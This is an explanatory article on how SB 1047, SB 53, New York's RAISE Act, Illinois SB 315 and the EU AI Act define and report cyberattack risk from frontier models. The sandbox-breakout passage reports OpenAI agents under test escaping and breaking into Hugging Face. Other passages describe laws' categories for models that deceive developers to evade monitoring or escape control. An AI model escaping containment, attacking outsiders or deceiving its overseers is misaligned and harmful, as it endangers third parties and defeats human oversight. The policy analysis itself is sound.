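# Cyberattack risk as a trigger in frontier AI laws

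## What it means for a cyberattack to trigger a frontier AI law

Frontier AI laws place duties on the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence models, the general-purpose systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude. California, New York and Illinois have enacted such laws, and the European Union regulates the same class of models through its AI Act and a voluntary code of practice. Lawmakers tied these duties to short lists of very serious harms, such as making a biological weapon, rather than to everything an AI system might get wrong. Each list includes some form of cyberattack, but people have disputed which form it should be since California's legislature took up the subject in 2024.

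A trigger is a condition in a law that brings a duty into force. In many countries, for example, diagnosing measles triggers a doctor's duty to notify the health authorities. In California's current law, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the central trigger is "catastrophic risk". This is roughly a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident and by one of a few listed routes. One of these routes is a cyberattack that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight.

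### What a trigger does

A trigger determines which dangers a developer has to study before anything has happened. SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's archive of AI legislation as *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), requires large developers to publish a frontier AI framework. The framework describes how the company decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, how it reduces that risk, and how it reviews its assessments and mitigations before releasing the model or using it extensively in-house. The developer must also include summaries of its assessments in a public report with each new model. Every three months, unless it sets another reasonable schedule, it must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from its internal use of its models. SB 53 does not require developers to test for kinds of cyberattack that fall outside its definition of "catastrophic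 risk", though they may still do so.

Reporting depends on a second term, "critical safety incident", which refers to an event that has already occurred. Of the four kinds, one is harm that results when a catastrophic risk comes true, two others require a death or bodily injury, and the last concerns a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring. A narrow definition of catastrophic risk therefore reduces both the tests that a company must run before release and the events that it must disclose afterwards. By contrast, the California Legislature's earlier *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) made certain events reportable if they demonstrably increased the risk of a "critical harm", its term for the gravest outcomes, so a near miss could have qualified.

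The two California texts part most sharply over punishment. SB 1047 reserved its heaviest civil penalty for violations that caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or that posed an imminent threat to public safety. The penalty could reach 10 percent of the cost of the computing power that went into training the model, and 30 percent for a repeat. For the cheapest model within the bill's scope, which cost a little over $100 million to train, that comes to about $10 million and $30 million. SB 53 has a ceiling of $1 million per violation, and the violations are of another sort: failing to publish a required document, making a false statement about the risks, failing to report an incident, or departing from one's own framework. An AI-run attack that destroyed $2 billion of property would therefore bring no fine under SB 53 in itself. A fine could follow if the developer kept the attack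 from the state or had ignored its own framework beforehand. (Other remedies, such as a lawsuit for negligence, stay available, because the act leaves existing law in place.)

SB 1047 would also have prohibited developers from releasing a model if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm. No enacted state law retains this prohibition. The 2024 dispute over the bill's cyber wording was therefore about what could keep a product off the market. In SB 53, similar wording mostly determines what a company must document and report to the state. It also affects whistleblower protection, which covers employees who work on these risks when they disclose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk.

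### Who has to comply, and since when

Two thresholds determine which companies the three state laws cover. A general-purpose model is a "frontier model" if its training used more than 10^26 computing operations, such as additions and multiplications, including any later training that the developer applies to an existing model. A "frontier developer" is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding calendar year. As the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2025) explained, most of SB 53 applies only to large frontier developers, while the basic transparency reports and the whistleblower rules apply to every frontier developer. Every frontier developer must also report critical safety incidents, but the act's civil penalties apply only to large ones, so a smaller developer that fails to report faces no fine under the act.

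SB 1047 applied to models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train, and to some costly modified versions of them, regardless of the developer's revenue.

California's legislators acknowledged in the findings of SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might one day pose catastrophic risks too. The law requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates each year to the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer, with the first recommendations due by 1 January 2027. The review does not cover the definition of catastrophic risk, so there is no scheduled check of the cyber wording against models' current capabilities.

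| Instrument | Dates | Whom it covers | Time allowed to report an incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Legislature passed it on 28 and 29 August 2024; governor vetoed it on 29 September 2024 | Developers of models above 10^26 operations and $100 million in training cost | 72 hours |
| EU code of practice, Safety and Security chapter | Published 10 July 2025; the AI Act's duties on these models apply from 2 August 2025 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk that sign the code | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach |
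| California SB 53 | Signed 29 September 2025; mostly in force since 1 January 2026 | Developers above 10^26 operations, with fuller duties above $500 million in revenue | 15 days |
| New York RAISE Act | Signed 19 December 2025; amended 27 March 2026; in force from 1 January 2027 | As in SB 53 | 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315 | Signed 6 July 2026; in force from 1 January 2027, with some duties from 2028 | As in SB 53 | 72 hours |

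Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 a year to the day after he vetoed SB 1047 (the veto date is in BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047*). The other states followed SB 53's wording closely. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed a first version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and negotiated a replacement with lawmakers, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The replacement, published in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repealed the original article and adopted SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk almost word for word. It kept a shorter reporting deadline than SB 53 and set higher fines, up to $3 million for a repeat violation.

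Illinois came next, using what Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls "the same core regulatory template" and adding a yearly independent audit. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) says Governor JB Pritzker signed the law on 6 July, while Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) says 7 July. JURIST's *Illinois governor enacts legislation holding AI companies accountable for safety risks* (2026) reported that he signed it on a Monday, which fits 6 July.

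The EU's AI Act binds every provider of a general-purpose model with "systemic risk", the act's term for large-scale dangers that come from the most capable models. The code sets out one way to comply. Its drafting chairs, in a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents* page, called it a voluntary tool and named OpenAI's o3 as an example of the models they had in mind. According to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, regulators presume that a company that signs the code and adheres to it complies with the act. The reporting deadlines in the table come from a summary by the law firm BCLP.

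### Four cyber terms

A cyberattack is an attempt to break into, disrupt or damage computer systems without permission, as when intruders scramble a hospital's patient records and demand payment to restore them. A vulnerability is a software flaw that makes an attack possible, such as a login page that lets in anyone who leaves the password blank. An exploit is the method or code that uses the flaw, such as a script that sends blank passwords to every hospital running that page. Critical infrastructure means the systems whose failure would endanger public safety or the economy. The Los Angeles Times' *AI safety bill passes California Legislature* (2024) uses power plants as its example of what SB 1047 was meant to protect.

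SB 1047 defined critical infrastructure but not "cyberattack", and the California, New York and Illinois laws don't define "cyberattack" either. (For Illinois, this refers to the text of the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* before the Illinois General Assembly in May 2026.) A break-in that causes damage is an easy case. But if a model maps a company's network and looks for weak points without breaking in, a regulator would have to decide whether that is a cyberattack without a definition in the law.

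### Attacks by a model and attacks on its developer

Lawyers and journalists use "cyber risk" for two dangers, and the same laws deal with both. In the first, a model carries out a cyberattack, or helps a person carry one out, against a third party such as a bank, a water company or a ministry. The EU code's term for this is "cyber offence". In the second, an intruder or a disloyal employee attacks the developer to steal or alter the model itself. The target is the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds. Anyone who copies them can run the model on their own machines, where the developer can't see how it is used.

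SB 53 covers cyberattacks by a model in its definition of catastrophic risk. It covers the developer's own defences separately, in the list of things the developer's framework must describe, which includes "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer". The reporting rules also separate the two. Oddly, theft of the weights is a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury, so the theft alone would not be reportable under that heading. The act's whistleblower chapter uses a wider definition of the term, in which property damage is enough, but only to help identify which employees are protected.

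The European texts make the same distinction. Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)*, a copy of the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, shows that Article 55 puts the duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks and the duty to protect the model and its physical infrastructure in separate paragraphs. Cyber offence falls under the first duty. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) lists it among the four risks that need particular attention under the code of practice, along with loss of control and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The two duties are connected, because a stolen model can be used to attack people without its developer's safeguards. The European Commission's *Recital 110*, part of the act's explanatory preamble, includes model security among the conditions that influence systemic risk.

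Commentators often confuse attacks on a model with attacks carried out with its help. IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, wrote in *California awaits fate of legislature-approved AI safety bill* that SB 1047 required companies to screen their models for "potential cybersecurity and infrastructure risks". A reader new to the bill could take that to mean checking whether hackers can get into the model, but the bill addressed whether the model could help bring down a power grid. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, described the EU code's rules on systemic risk management as including mandates on cyber and physical security and on insider threats, which are measures to protect the developer.

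SB 1047 also mixed attacks on a model with misuse of it. One clause in its list of reportable incidents grouped theft, "malicious use" and "escape" of the weights. Another required developers to adopt cybersecurity protections against both unauthorised access to the model and its misuse, as if the same protections would work for both.

A company can secure its model weights perfectly and still release a model that is used to attack others, because customers can use the model without access to its weights. Guarding weights requires access controls, vetted staff and hardened servers, while limiting cyber offence requires testing what the model can do against real software, training it to refuse certain requests, and monitoring how customers use it. If a regulator or auditor accepts evidence of weight security as evidence that offensive use is under control, the developer's paperwork looks complete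 even though nobody has checked whether the model can write a working exploit. SB 53's weight-protection provision covers only unreleased weights, so it stops applying once a company publishes them for anyone to download. The model can still be used in attacks, and the developer can no longer cut off anyone's access.

The two dangers meet when a model breaks out of a sandbox, a computer environment sealed off from the rest of the network, where developers test its hacking skills. If the model escapes by exploiting a vulnerability in the sandbox, the developer's own cybersecurity has failed. If it then enters another company's servers, it has also committed a cyberattack on an outsider, as agents under test at OpenAI did in July 2026 when they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The clause in SB 1047 that grouped theft with escape is awkward elsewhere but suits this case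 rather well. Under SB 53, the same event involves the cyberattack route, a separate route for models that evade their developer's control, and the part of the framework on models that get around oversight. A developer that treats the breakout only as a security lapse will repair the sandbox but may overlook what the breakout showed about the model's ability to attack, while one that treats it only as a finding about the model will leave the vulnerability open to other intruders, including humans.

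## The case for counting help with attacks on critical infrastructure: California's SB 1047

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024. The advocacy groups Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice sponsored it. The bill as introduced, the State of California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), opened with findings that listed "weapons with cyber-offensive capabilities" alongside biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, and the phrase was still in the bill when it reached the governor.

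The best argument for treating these attacks as a separate harm is that a model could make more people capable of them. To black out a city, an attacker has to know how a utility's control systems work, find a flaw in them and take many steps in the right order. Few people can do this, but a model could supply the missing knowledge. The blackout is the same whether the model sends the commands or a person types them in from its instructions. In 2024 people mostly used these models by asking questions and reading the answers, so an attack by a person with a model's advice was also a nearer prospect than one by a model alone. If the law had counted only attacks that models carried out themselves, developers would have had no legal reason to check what their model would tell a saboteur.

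Without a cyber clause, the rest of the bill would not have filled that gap. A separate clause covered models that commit what would be crimes, but only when they act with limited human oversight. A hacker who asks for help at each step is overseeing the model fairly closely, so only a vague catch-all would have applied.

Wiener's argument was mostly about timing. He told the state senate's judiciary committee that the largest existing models had used about 10^25 operations in training, a tenth of the bill's threshold. Safety tests suggested that these models lacked the dangerous capabilities but showed "warning signs" that much larger ones might have them, so developers should start testing at the next size up. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), an analysis for a hearing on 2 April, supported him by citing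 a paper by Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, who argued that rules written after the first concrete harms would almost certainly come too late. The committee also noted that seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, had promised the White House in 2023 to test their systems before release for biosecurity and cybersecurity risks, among others, so in its view the bill would mostly require what they had already volunteered to do.

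None of this showed that a model could help bring down a power grid, and Wiener conceded that models at the time probably could not. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, AI researchers whose support the committee quoted, spoke about the risks of powerful AI in general. The case was precautionary, and it depended on testing being a small burden compared with the possible harm.

### What the bill counted as critical harm

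The final text, in LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB1047 Compare Versions* (2024), lists four kinds of "critical harm", which count only if a model within the bill's scope "caused or materially enabled" them. The first is the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon resulting in mass casualties. The second is mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage resulting from a model conducting a "cyberattack or series of cyberattacks" on critical infrastructure, or giving "precise instructions" for one.

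A model could meet this clause by breaking into a water company's control system itself, whether unsupervised or under a hacker's close direction. It could also meet it by telling a person which controller to attack, which flaw to use and what commands to send.

The bill does not define "precise instructions". The word "precise" presumably excludes a textbook account of how ransomware spreads and includes a detailed plan for attacking a particular utility. Much of the help that hackers would want falls between the two. If a model writes a working exploit and the hacker runs it, a court could treat the code as instructions, or it could decide that the model had supplied a tool rather than instructions. If a model only points out a vulnerability, without explaining how to exploit it, its help would be even harder to count as precise instructions.

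The target has to be critical infrastructure, which the bill defines by consequence rather than by a list of industries. It means assets, systems and networks, physical or virtual, whose loss would be "debilitating" for the economy, for public health, or for security or safety "in the state". The electricity grid qualifies easily. A clothing retailer probably doesn't, however much money it loses. The last three words also matter, because an attack on a pipeline in Nevada could count if it left southern California without fuel, while a blackout confined to Texas would not. (The definition had a second use. A developer carrying out an emergency shutdown of its model had to consider whether the shutdown would itself disrupt critical infrastructure.)

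Because SB 1047 covered a "series of cyberattacks", a prosecutor could have added up losses from several attacks. If a gang used one model's instructions to attack 50 hospitals and did $10 million of damage at each, no single attack would come near the threshold, but together they would reach $500 million. SB 53 later required the harm to come from one incident. SB 1047 also put no number on "mass casualties". Its cyber clause used the word "damage" where SB 53 has "property damage", so a court might have counted lost business as well as wrecked equipment. From 2026 the $500 million was to rise each year with California's consumer prices.

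The bill did not count a harm if it came from information that an ordinary person could reasonably get elsewhere, if the model had been combined with other software and did not materially add to that software's ability to do harm, or if the developer's creation, storage, use or release of the model had not caused or materially enabled the harm. *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, an unsigned explainer favourable to the bill, said that judges would often read the last exclusion as a "but-for" test of whether the attacker would have done the same damage without the developer's model.

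The third kind of critical harm, the autonomous-crime clause, uses the same $500 million and mass-casualty thresholds but does not limit the target. An unsupervised model that hacked the clothing retailer could fall under it if the hacking amounted to a crime that requires intent, recklessness or gross negligence. The fourth kind covers "other grave harms to public safety and security" of comparable severity. It might have covered an enormously damaging attack that fell outside the cyber clause because the help was imprecise or the target was not infrastructure. For supporters, such a catch-all guards against dangers that nobody has thought of. It also leaves a company unsure what to test for, and the bill gave no agency the power to settle the question by regulation. The state's Government Operations Agency could only issue guidance on preventing critical harms, and that guidance needed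 the approval of a nine-member board with a seat for an expert in the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure.

### Incidents without harm

The duty to report did not depend on anyone having suffered harm. An "artificial intelligence safety incident" was one that "demonstrably increases the risk of a critical harm" in any of four ways:

- a model acts autonomously in a way that no user requested;
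- someone steals, misuses or gains unauthorised access to the model's weights, or the weights leak or escape;
- the developer's technical or administrative controls fail critically;
- someone uses the model without authorisation to cause or materially enable a critical harm.

A developer had 72 hours to report an incident to the attorney general, starting when it learned of the incident or learned enough to reasonably believe one had occurred.

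If a model under test had begun, unprompted, to probe a power company's network, and an engineer had cut it off before it got in, SB 1047 would still have required the developer to consider whether the event had demonstrably raised the risk of a catastrophe, and to report it if so, even though no harm had occurred. The word "demonstrably" left room for a company to conclude that it had not, and an intrusion with no plausible path to mass casualties or $500 million of damage fell outside the bill's definition. Wiener told Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, in 2026 that he believed the bill would have covered that summer's attack by OpenAI's agents. SB 53 is narrower here because legislators limited several of its incident categories to events that "actually result in harm", in the words of a later analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

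Under the bill's first draft, any "sustained sequence of unsafe behavior" that no user had requested was an incident, whether or not it made a critical harm more likely. By June, the definition required an increased risk of critical harm.

### How the cyber clause changed during 2024

Legislators amended SB 1047 ten times between March and August, and the cyber clause had at least three forms.

| Version | The model's part | Size of harm | Number of attacks |
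|---|---|---|---|
| Introduced, February | Has a capability that someone could use to enable the harm, which would be "significantly more difficult" without such a model | $500 million of damage | One incident or several related ones |
| Assembly committee's text, June | Causes or enables the harm | Mass casualties or $500 million of damage | One incident or several related ones |
| Late August and final | Carries out the attack or gives precise instructions for it, and so causes or materially enables the harm | Mass casualties or $500 million of damage | One attack or a series |

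The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection rewrote the bill in June and gave its reasons in *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024). The bill had switched between "hazardous capability" and "critical harm", though both terms led back to the same list. The committee dropped "hazardous capability" and made the bill refer throughout to the risk of causing or enabling a critical harm.

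The committee also removed the condition that the harm be significantly more difficult to cause without the model. It gave the example of a robot that goes on a stabbing spree, whose maker could escape the bill by arguing that anyone can pick up a knife. Wiener and the sponsors explained that they had only meant to exclude information that people could easily find elsewhere, so the committee replaced the condition with an exclusion for publicly accessible information. The committee called this solution "imperfect", and Wiener agreed to keep working on it.

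This change mattered more for cyberattacks than the robot example suggests. Much hacking is slow work that a competent person could do by hand, such as trying thousands of stolen passwords. Under the February wording, a developer could have argued that its model had only saved the attacker some time. The June exclusion covers only information, so a developer could no longer make that argument about a model that did the work itself.

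The committee added mass casualties to the clause without giving a reason. Until then, an attack that killed hundreds of patients by shutting down ventilators would have met the cyber clause only if it also caused $500 million in damage, although the bill's catch-all clause might have covered it.

The words about conducting an attack or giving precise instructions were added between the June text and the version of 22 August. They narrowed the clause, which in June had covered a model that enabled an attack in any way. It isn't clear who asked for the change. Wiener had promised the committee to work on a narrow exemption for information that models produce, and "precise" may have been added for that purpose. The unsigned explainer and an article by ASIS International both mention instructions but not attacks that the model conducts itself. Both may be loose paraphrases, or an intermediate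 draft may have named only instructions.

### Objections to the clause, and the replies

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, supported the bill but told the Senate Judiciary Committee that the $500 million damage floor was "remarkably high" and very hard to assess in early testing. It wanted developers to examine any model that could help attack critical infrastructure, whatever the likely cost of the damage. The objection is strong because a test can show whether a model finds and exploits a flaw in a copy of a utility's software, but not how long an outage would last or what it would cost. Legislators kept the floor. The final bill required a developer to assess whether its model was reasonably capable of causing a critical harm, and to state each year the likely "nature and magnitude" of such harms, so companies would have had to make the estimate that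 the institute thought impractical.

The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade association, said the bill forced developers into "speculative fiction about imagined threats". The committee answered that industry leaders and leading academics had called for action on the risk of human extinction from AI. This showed that the concern was credible, but the statement the committee relied on doesn't mention cyberattacks, so the case for the cyber clause still rested on forecasts. Eight of California's members of Congress later called the bill's concerns "hypothetical" in a letter to Governor Newsom, according to Mission Local. OpenAI's leadership also opposed the bill.

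In criticising the bill's shutdown rules, a coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce told the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection that liability "should rest with the user who intended to do harm", since no developer can foresee or block every misuse. This objection applies directly to the "precise instructions" wording, which covers attacks carried out by someone other than the developer. The bill's defenders replied that ordinary negligence law already requires companies to take reasonable care against foreseeable harm, and that the ban on release applied only where the risk of mass casualties or massive economic damage was unreasonable. Their reply is strongest for models that a company runs on its own servers, where it can test what the model will tell a would-be saboteur and refuse the request. It is weaker once the company has published the weights, because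 users can then remove the refusals.

The coalition had more success with a technical objection. The early drafts let a developer avoid most of the duties if it could show, before training, that its model would have no hazardous capability. The coalition called this exemption a catch-22 because nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet. The Senate committee pointed out that a developer unable to make this showing could still train its model, with safeguards. The Assembly committee nonetheless found the arrangement confusing and removed the exemption. The coalition can't have wanted this result, because every developer above the threshold then had to assess its model for critical harms.

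Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, objected to enforcing rules before any harm had occurred. The Los Angeles Times (2024) reported that Anthropic, in a letter of 23 July, asked legislators to hold companies responsible for catastrophes they cause instead. Wiener said that his August amendments addressed Anthropic's concerns. The final text replaced a duty to give "reasonable assurance" against critical harm with a duty to take "reasonable care", and replaced certification under penalty of perjury with a signed statement. It kept the ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk, so the bill still applied before any attack.

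### The veto

The Senate approved an earlier version of the bill by 32 votes to 1. The final votes were 30 to 9 in the Senate and 48 to 16 in the Assembly, according to a copy of Wikipedia's article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, though the Los Angeles Times reported the Assembly vote at the time as 41 to 9. Newsom vetoed the bill a month after the final votes.

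In his veto message, he objected that the bill selected models by their cost and size, which could give the public a false sense of security when smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. The Chamber of Commerce's coalition had raised this objection in April, when it told the Senate Judiciary Committee that the bill equated size with risk and so missed "small but malicious models". He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, and he wanted rules based more firmly on evidence of what AI systems can do. He agreed with Wiener that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting. He did not criticise the cyber clause, and his objections would have applied equally to a bill without it.

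## The case for counting only autonomous, catastrophic attacks: California's SB 53

After the veto, Newsom convened a panel of experts to determine what kind of law the evidence would support. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Jennifer Tour Chayes of UC Berkeley led the panel. On 17 June 2025 it published the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which recommended that developers disclose how they manage risks and report serious incidents, but did not endorse any bill. Wiener then rewrote SB 53, which had mostly concerned whistleblowers and a public computing cluster, around those recommendations.

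The resulting act counts a cyberattack only when a model carries it out without meaningful human oversight and the harm is catastrophic. It generally doesn't count the harm when a model helps someone black out a city, although it does when a model gives someone expert help in making a nerve agent.

### What "catastrophic risk" means

The definition in AGORA's copy of the act starts with "a foreseeable and material risk", so a developer can have duties before anyone has attacked anything. "Foreseeable" presumably means that a competent developer could anticipate the risk, and "material" that the risk is more than trivial. The act attaches no probability to either word. A developer that puts the chance of a billion-dollar attack at one in a thousand has to decide for itself whether that is material. The Chamber of Progress complained to legislators in July 2025 that the definition lacked "clear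 and objective thresholds". (Its letter attacked the phrase "materially likely", which was not in the July text, but the complaint fits the actual words too.)

The risk must be that the developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model will materially contribute to the harm. This test is probably easier to meet than SB 1047's "caused or materially enabled", since a developer can contribute to a disaster that has several causes. The word "storage" matters for cyberattacks because, if thieves copied a model from a badly guarded server and it then attacked a bank on its own, the developer's storage of the model would have contributed to the harm.

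A single incident must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property losses. Deaths and serious injuries count together, so 40 deaths and 15 serious injuries are enough. Casualties and property losses can't be combined, so an attack that seriously injured 45 people and destroyed $900 million of property would not meet either threshold. Property can be "tangible or intangible", which could include wiped databases as well as burnt-out transformers, but a fall in a company's share price doesn't count.

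In that incident, the model must have done at least one of the following:

- provided expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- acted, with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision, in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it;
- evaded the control of its developer or its user.

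Only the item on weapons covers help given to a human attacker. An attacker who asks a model for a plan, checks each step and runs the commands is supervising it, so the cyber item would not apply, however much the model contributed. It is much harder to say when supervision stops being "meaningful." The item on evading control has no condition about supervision, so a model that escaped its developer and then disabled a payment network could qualify even if lawyers disagreed about whether its conduct was a cyberattack.

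In other ways the cyber wording is wider than SB 1047's cyber clause, which covered only attacks on critical infrastructure that mattered to California. SB 53's definition mentions neither critical infrastructure nor California. A cyberattack by an unsupervised model that did $2 billion of damage to a clothing retailer in Ohio would meet it.

The act defines "property" but not "cyberattack". The omission matters more than it would for murder or theft, which appear in the same item and get their meaning from criminal law. The act lists "cyberattack" separately from those crimes, so nobody has to show that a human who did the same thing would be guilty of an offence. Suppose a bank hires a company to test its defences with a model, and the model accidentally knocks out the bank's payments for a week. In ordinary speech this is an accident rather than an attack, and the bank gave permission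 for the test, but the act doesn't say whether permission matters.

The act also excludes lawful activity of the federal government, such as a lawful American military cyber operation that uses a frontier model. It excludes harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm, which would protect a developer whose model merely started a hacking tool that someone else had written. The exclusion for information that is already public has less effect on cyberattacks than on weapons, because the cyber item concerns what a model does rather than what it tells people.

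### The four kinds of critical safety incident

The act lists four kinds of "critical safety incident", which developers have 15 days to report to the Office of Emergency Services:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, modifies them or takes them, and this results in death or bodily injury;
- harm results from the "materialization of a catastrophic risk";
- a developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
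- a frontier model uses deceptive techniques to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk.

Most cyberattacks injure nobody, so an attack on an outside company would normally be reportable only under the item on catastrophic risk. The natural reading is that such a risk materialises when the harm in its definition occurs, which is more than 50 casualties or more than $1 billion in losses. On that reading, if an unsupervised model broke into a payroll company and stole $300 million, its developer would have nothing to report under that item.

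The item on deception requires no harm. *What They Are Saying*, a press release Senator Scott Wiener's office issued after the bill passed, gives the example of a model that lies during routine testing about how well its safeguards work. A model that hid a break-in from its developer's monitoring might also qualify if the deception demonstrably raised the risk of a catastrophe, but one that broke in openly and left a full log would not.

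The same press release lists "major cyber-attacks" among the incidents that companies would have to report, but the act requires reports only of attacks that are major by its own standard. Most people would call the theft of $300 million from a payroll company a major cyberattack, but it wouldn't meet that standard. The press release also lists "model-enabled CBRN threats" (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), though under the act a threat that has harmed nobody isn't reportable unless the model deceived its developer. Anyone who relied on the senator's summary would expect companies to report far more than the act requires.

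A faster rule applies in emergencies, but it has the same limit. A developer has 24 hours to tell the police or another suitable authority if a critical safety incident "poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury". The event must already be a critical safety incident. If a model were in the middle of shutting down a hospital's systems and no patient had yet come to harm, the 24-hour rule would not apply unless the model had also deceived its developer. (A company could of course call the police anyway.)

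In August 2026 OpenAI asked California to add to SB 53 (Quiroz-Gutierrez 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). OpenAI made the request after its models broke into Hugging Face without triggering any disclosure rule, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

### How the wording narrowed during 2025

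The act's wording on cyberattacks is much narrower than the wording legislators were considering two months before they passed it. *SB 53* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a hearing on 16 July, describes the bill as Wiener amended it on 8 July and the changes the committee then made with his agreement. The committee's analysis for 11 September describes the 5 September version, whose wording on cyberattacks became law.

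| | Text of 8 July | After the committee's July changes | Text of 5 September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths or serious injuries | More than 100 | More than 50 | More than 50 |
| Losses above $1 billion | Damage to "rights in money or property" | Damage to or loss of property | The same, leaving out falls in share value |
| Events that count together | One incident, scheme or course of conduct | The same | One incident |
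| Model's part in a cyberattack | Conducts it or assists in it | The same | Carries it out without meaningful human oversight |
| Exclusion for public information | None | None | Yes |
| Reportable without any harm | Theft of weights; deception of the developer | The same, plus a model reaching one of the developer's own risk thresholds for the first time | Deception that materially increases catastrophic risk |
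| Independent audits | None | Yearly from 2030 | None |
| Highest fine | Left blank | $10 million | $1 million |

The July version of the bill defined "catastrophic risk" using a separate term, "dangerous capability", which included the capacity to "conduct or assist in a cyberattack". Only other crimes, such as theft and extortion, had to be committed with limited human intervention. When the drafters merged "dangerous capability" into "catastrophic risk", they put cyberattacks and the other crimes in one item and applied a stricter test to both, requiring "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". They also removed the word "assist".

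The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote in September that the changes as a whole were meant "to address opposition concerns", but it did not explain this one. The change was most likely a response to a coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce, which had objected in July to the words "assist in a cyberattack". The coalition argued that ordinary software can already do that, and that criminals already use computers and the internet to disrupt critical infrastructure with ransomware. It suggested leaving cyber threats out altogether. The drafters kept cyberattacks but removed "assist", and the coalition no longer objected to the cyber wording in its September letter, as the committee reprinted it.

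The committee kept the same explanation for the cyber item after the bill's text changed. Both analyses justify the item by noting that a large-scale cyberattack "once required the acumen of a skilled computer scientist", whereas a model can now write the malicious code and can also find weaknesses to exploit by itself. But writing malicious code for a human attacker is assisting in a cyberattack, which the September text had stopped counting, so half of the September justification no longer applied to the item.

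The committee gave no reason for lowering the casualty figure from 100 to 50. This was the only change to the definition's numbers that widened the trigger, though it matters less for cyberattacks than for biological weapons.

The list of reportable incidents also shrank in ways that mostly affect cyber harm. The July version of the bill would have required a developer to report any theft of its model's weights and any loss of control that damaged property. By September, these incidents were reportable only if they caused death or bodily injury. This excluded ordinary intrusions, which can cost a company millions without injuring anyone.

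Two further changes reduced what outsiders can learn. The July text required developers to publish their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, meaning use by a company's own staff before release. The final act requires only a confidential summary to the state. The drafters also removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, and the committee pointed out that this would leave outside testers with none. This affects cyber risk because developers often hire outside specialists to test whether a model can hack.

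### The argument for a narrow trigger

The strongest defence of the cyber wording is that it focuses on what AI adds to an old problem. Newsom's working group advised lawmakers to concentrate on "marginal risk", meaning danger beyond what society already accepts from earlier technology such as search engines. People have used other people's software to attack computers for decades. As programmers come to use AI models for most of their work, criminals will too. A law that counted every attack in which a model had helped could soon count nearly every large attack. An attack that a model plans and carries out unsupervised is a newer danger. Computer worms also spread unsupervised, but unlike a model, they can't look for a new way in when the first one fails.

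The autonomy condition also addresses a complaint the Chamber's coalition made about SB 1047, that liability should rest with the user who meant to do harm. A criminal who directs each step of an attack is the obvious culprit, and the developer supplied one tool among several. But if nobody directs the model, the developer may be the only party that could have foreseen what it would do.

However, assistance can also add new risk. A model that coaches a novice through an attack on a power grid offers help that no search engine does, so the marginal-risk test does not exclude it. SB 53 accepts this reasoning for biological weapons, where expert-level help to a human is enough. The best available explanation for treating cyberattacks differently is that capable human hackers are much more common than people who can make a pandemic virus, so a model's help changes less for cyberattacks. That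 explanation is based on conditions in 2025, and it becomes weaker as models become better hackers than most of their users.

Supporters also argued that the state should start with a modest law, gather evidence through the reports it requires, and impose stronger rules only if that evidence justifies them. In his 2024 veto message, Newsom wrote that a California law "must be based on empirical evidence and science". The working group placed AI-enabled hacking among the risks with "unclear but growing evidence". The Secure AI Project, one of SB 53's sponsors, quoted that phrase to the committee in July and said the bill would both address these risks and gather more evidence about them.

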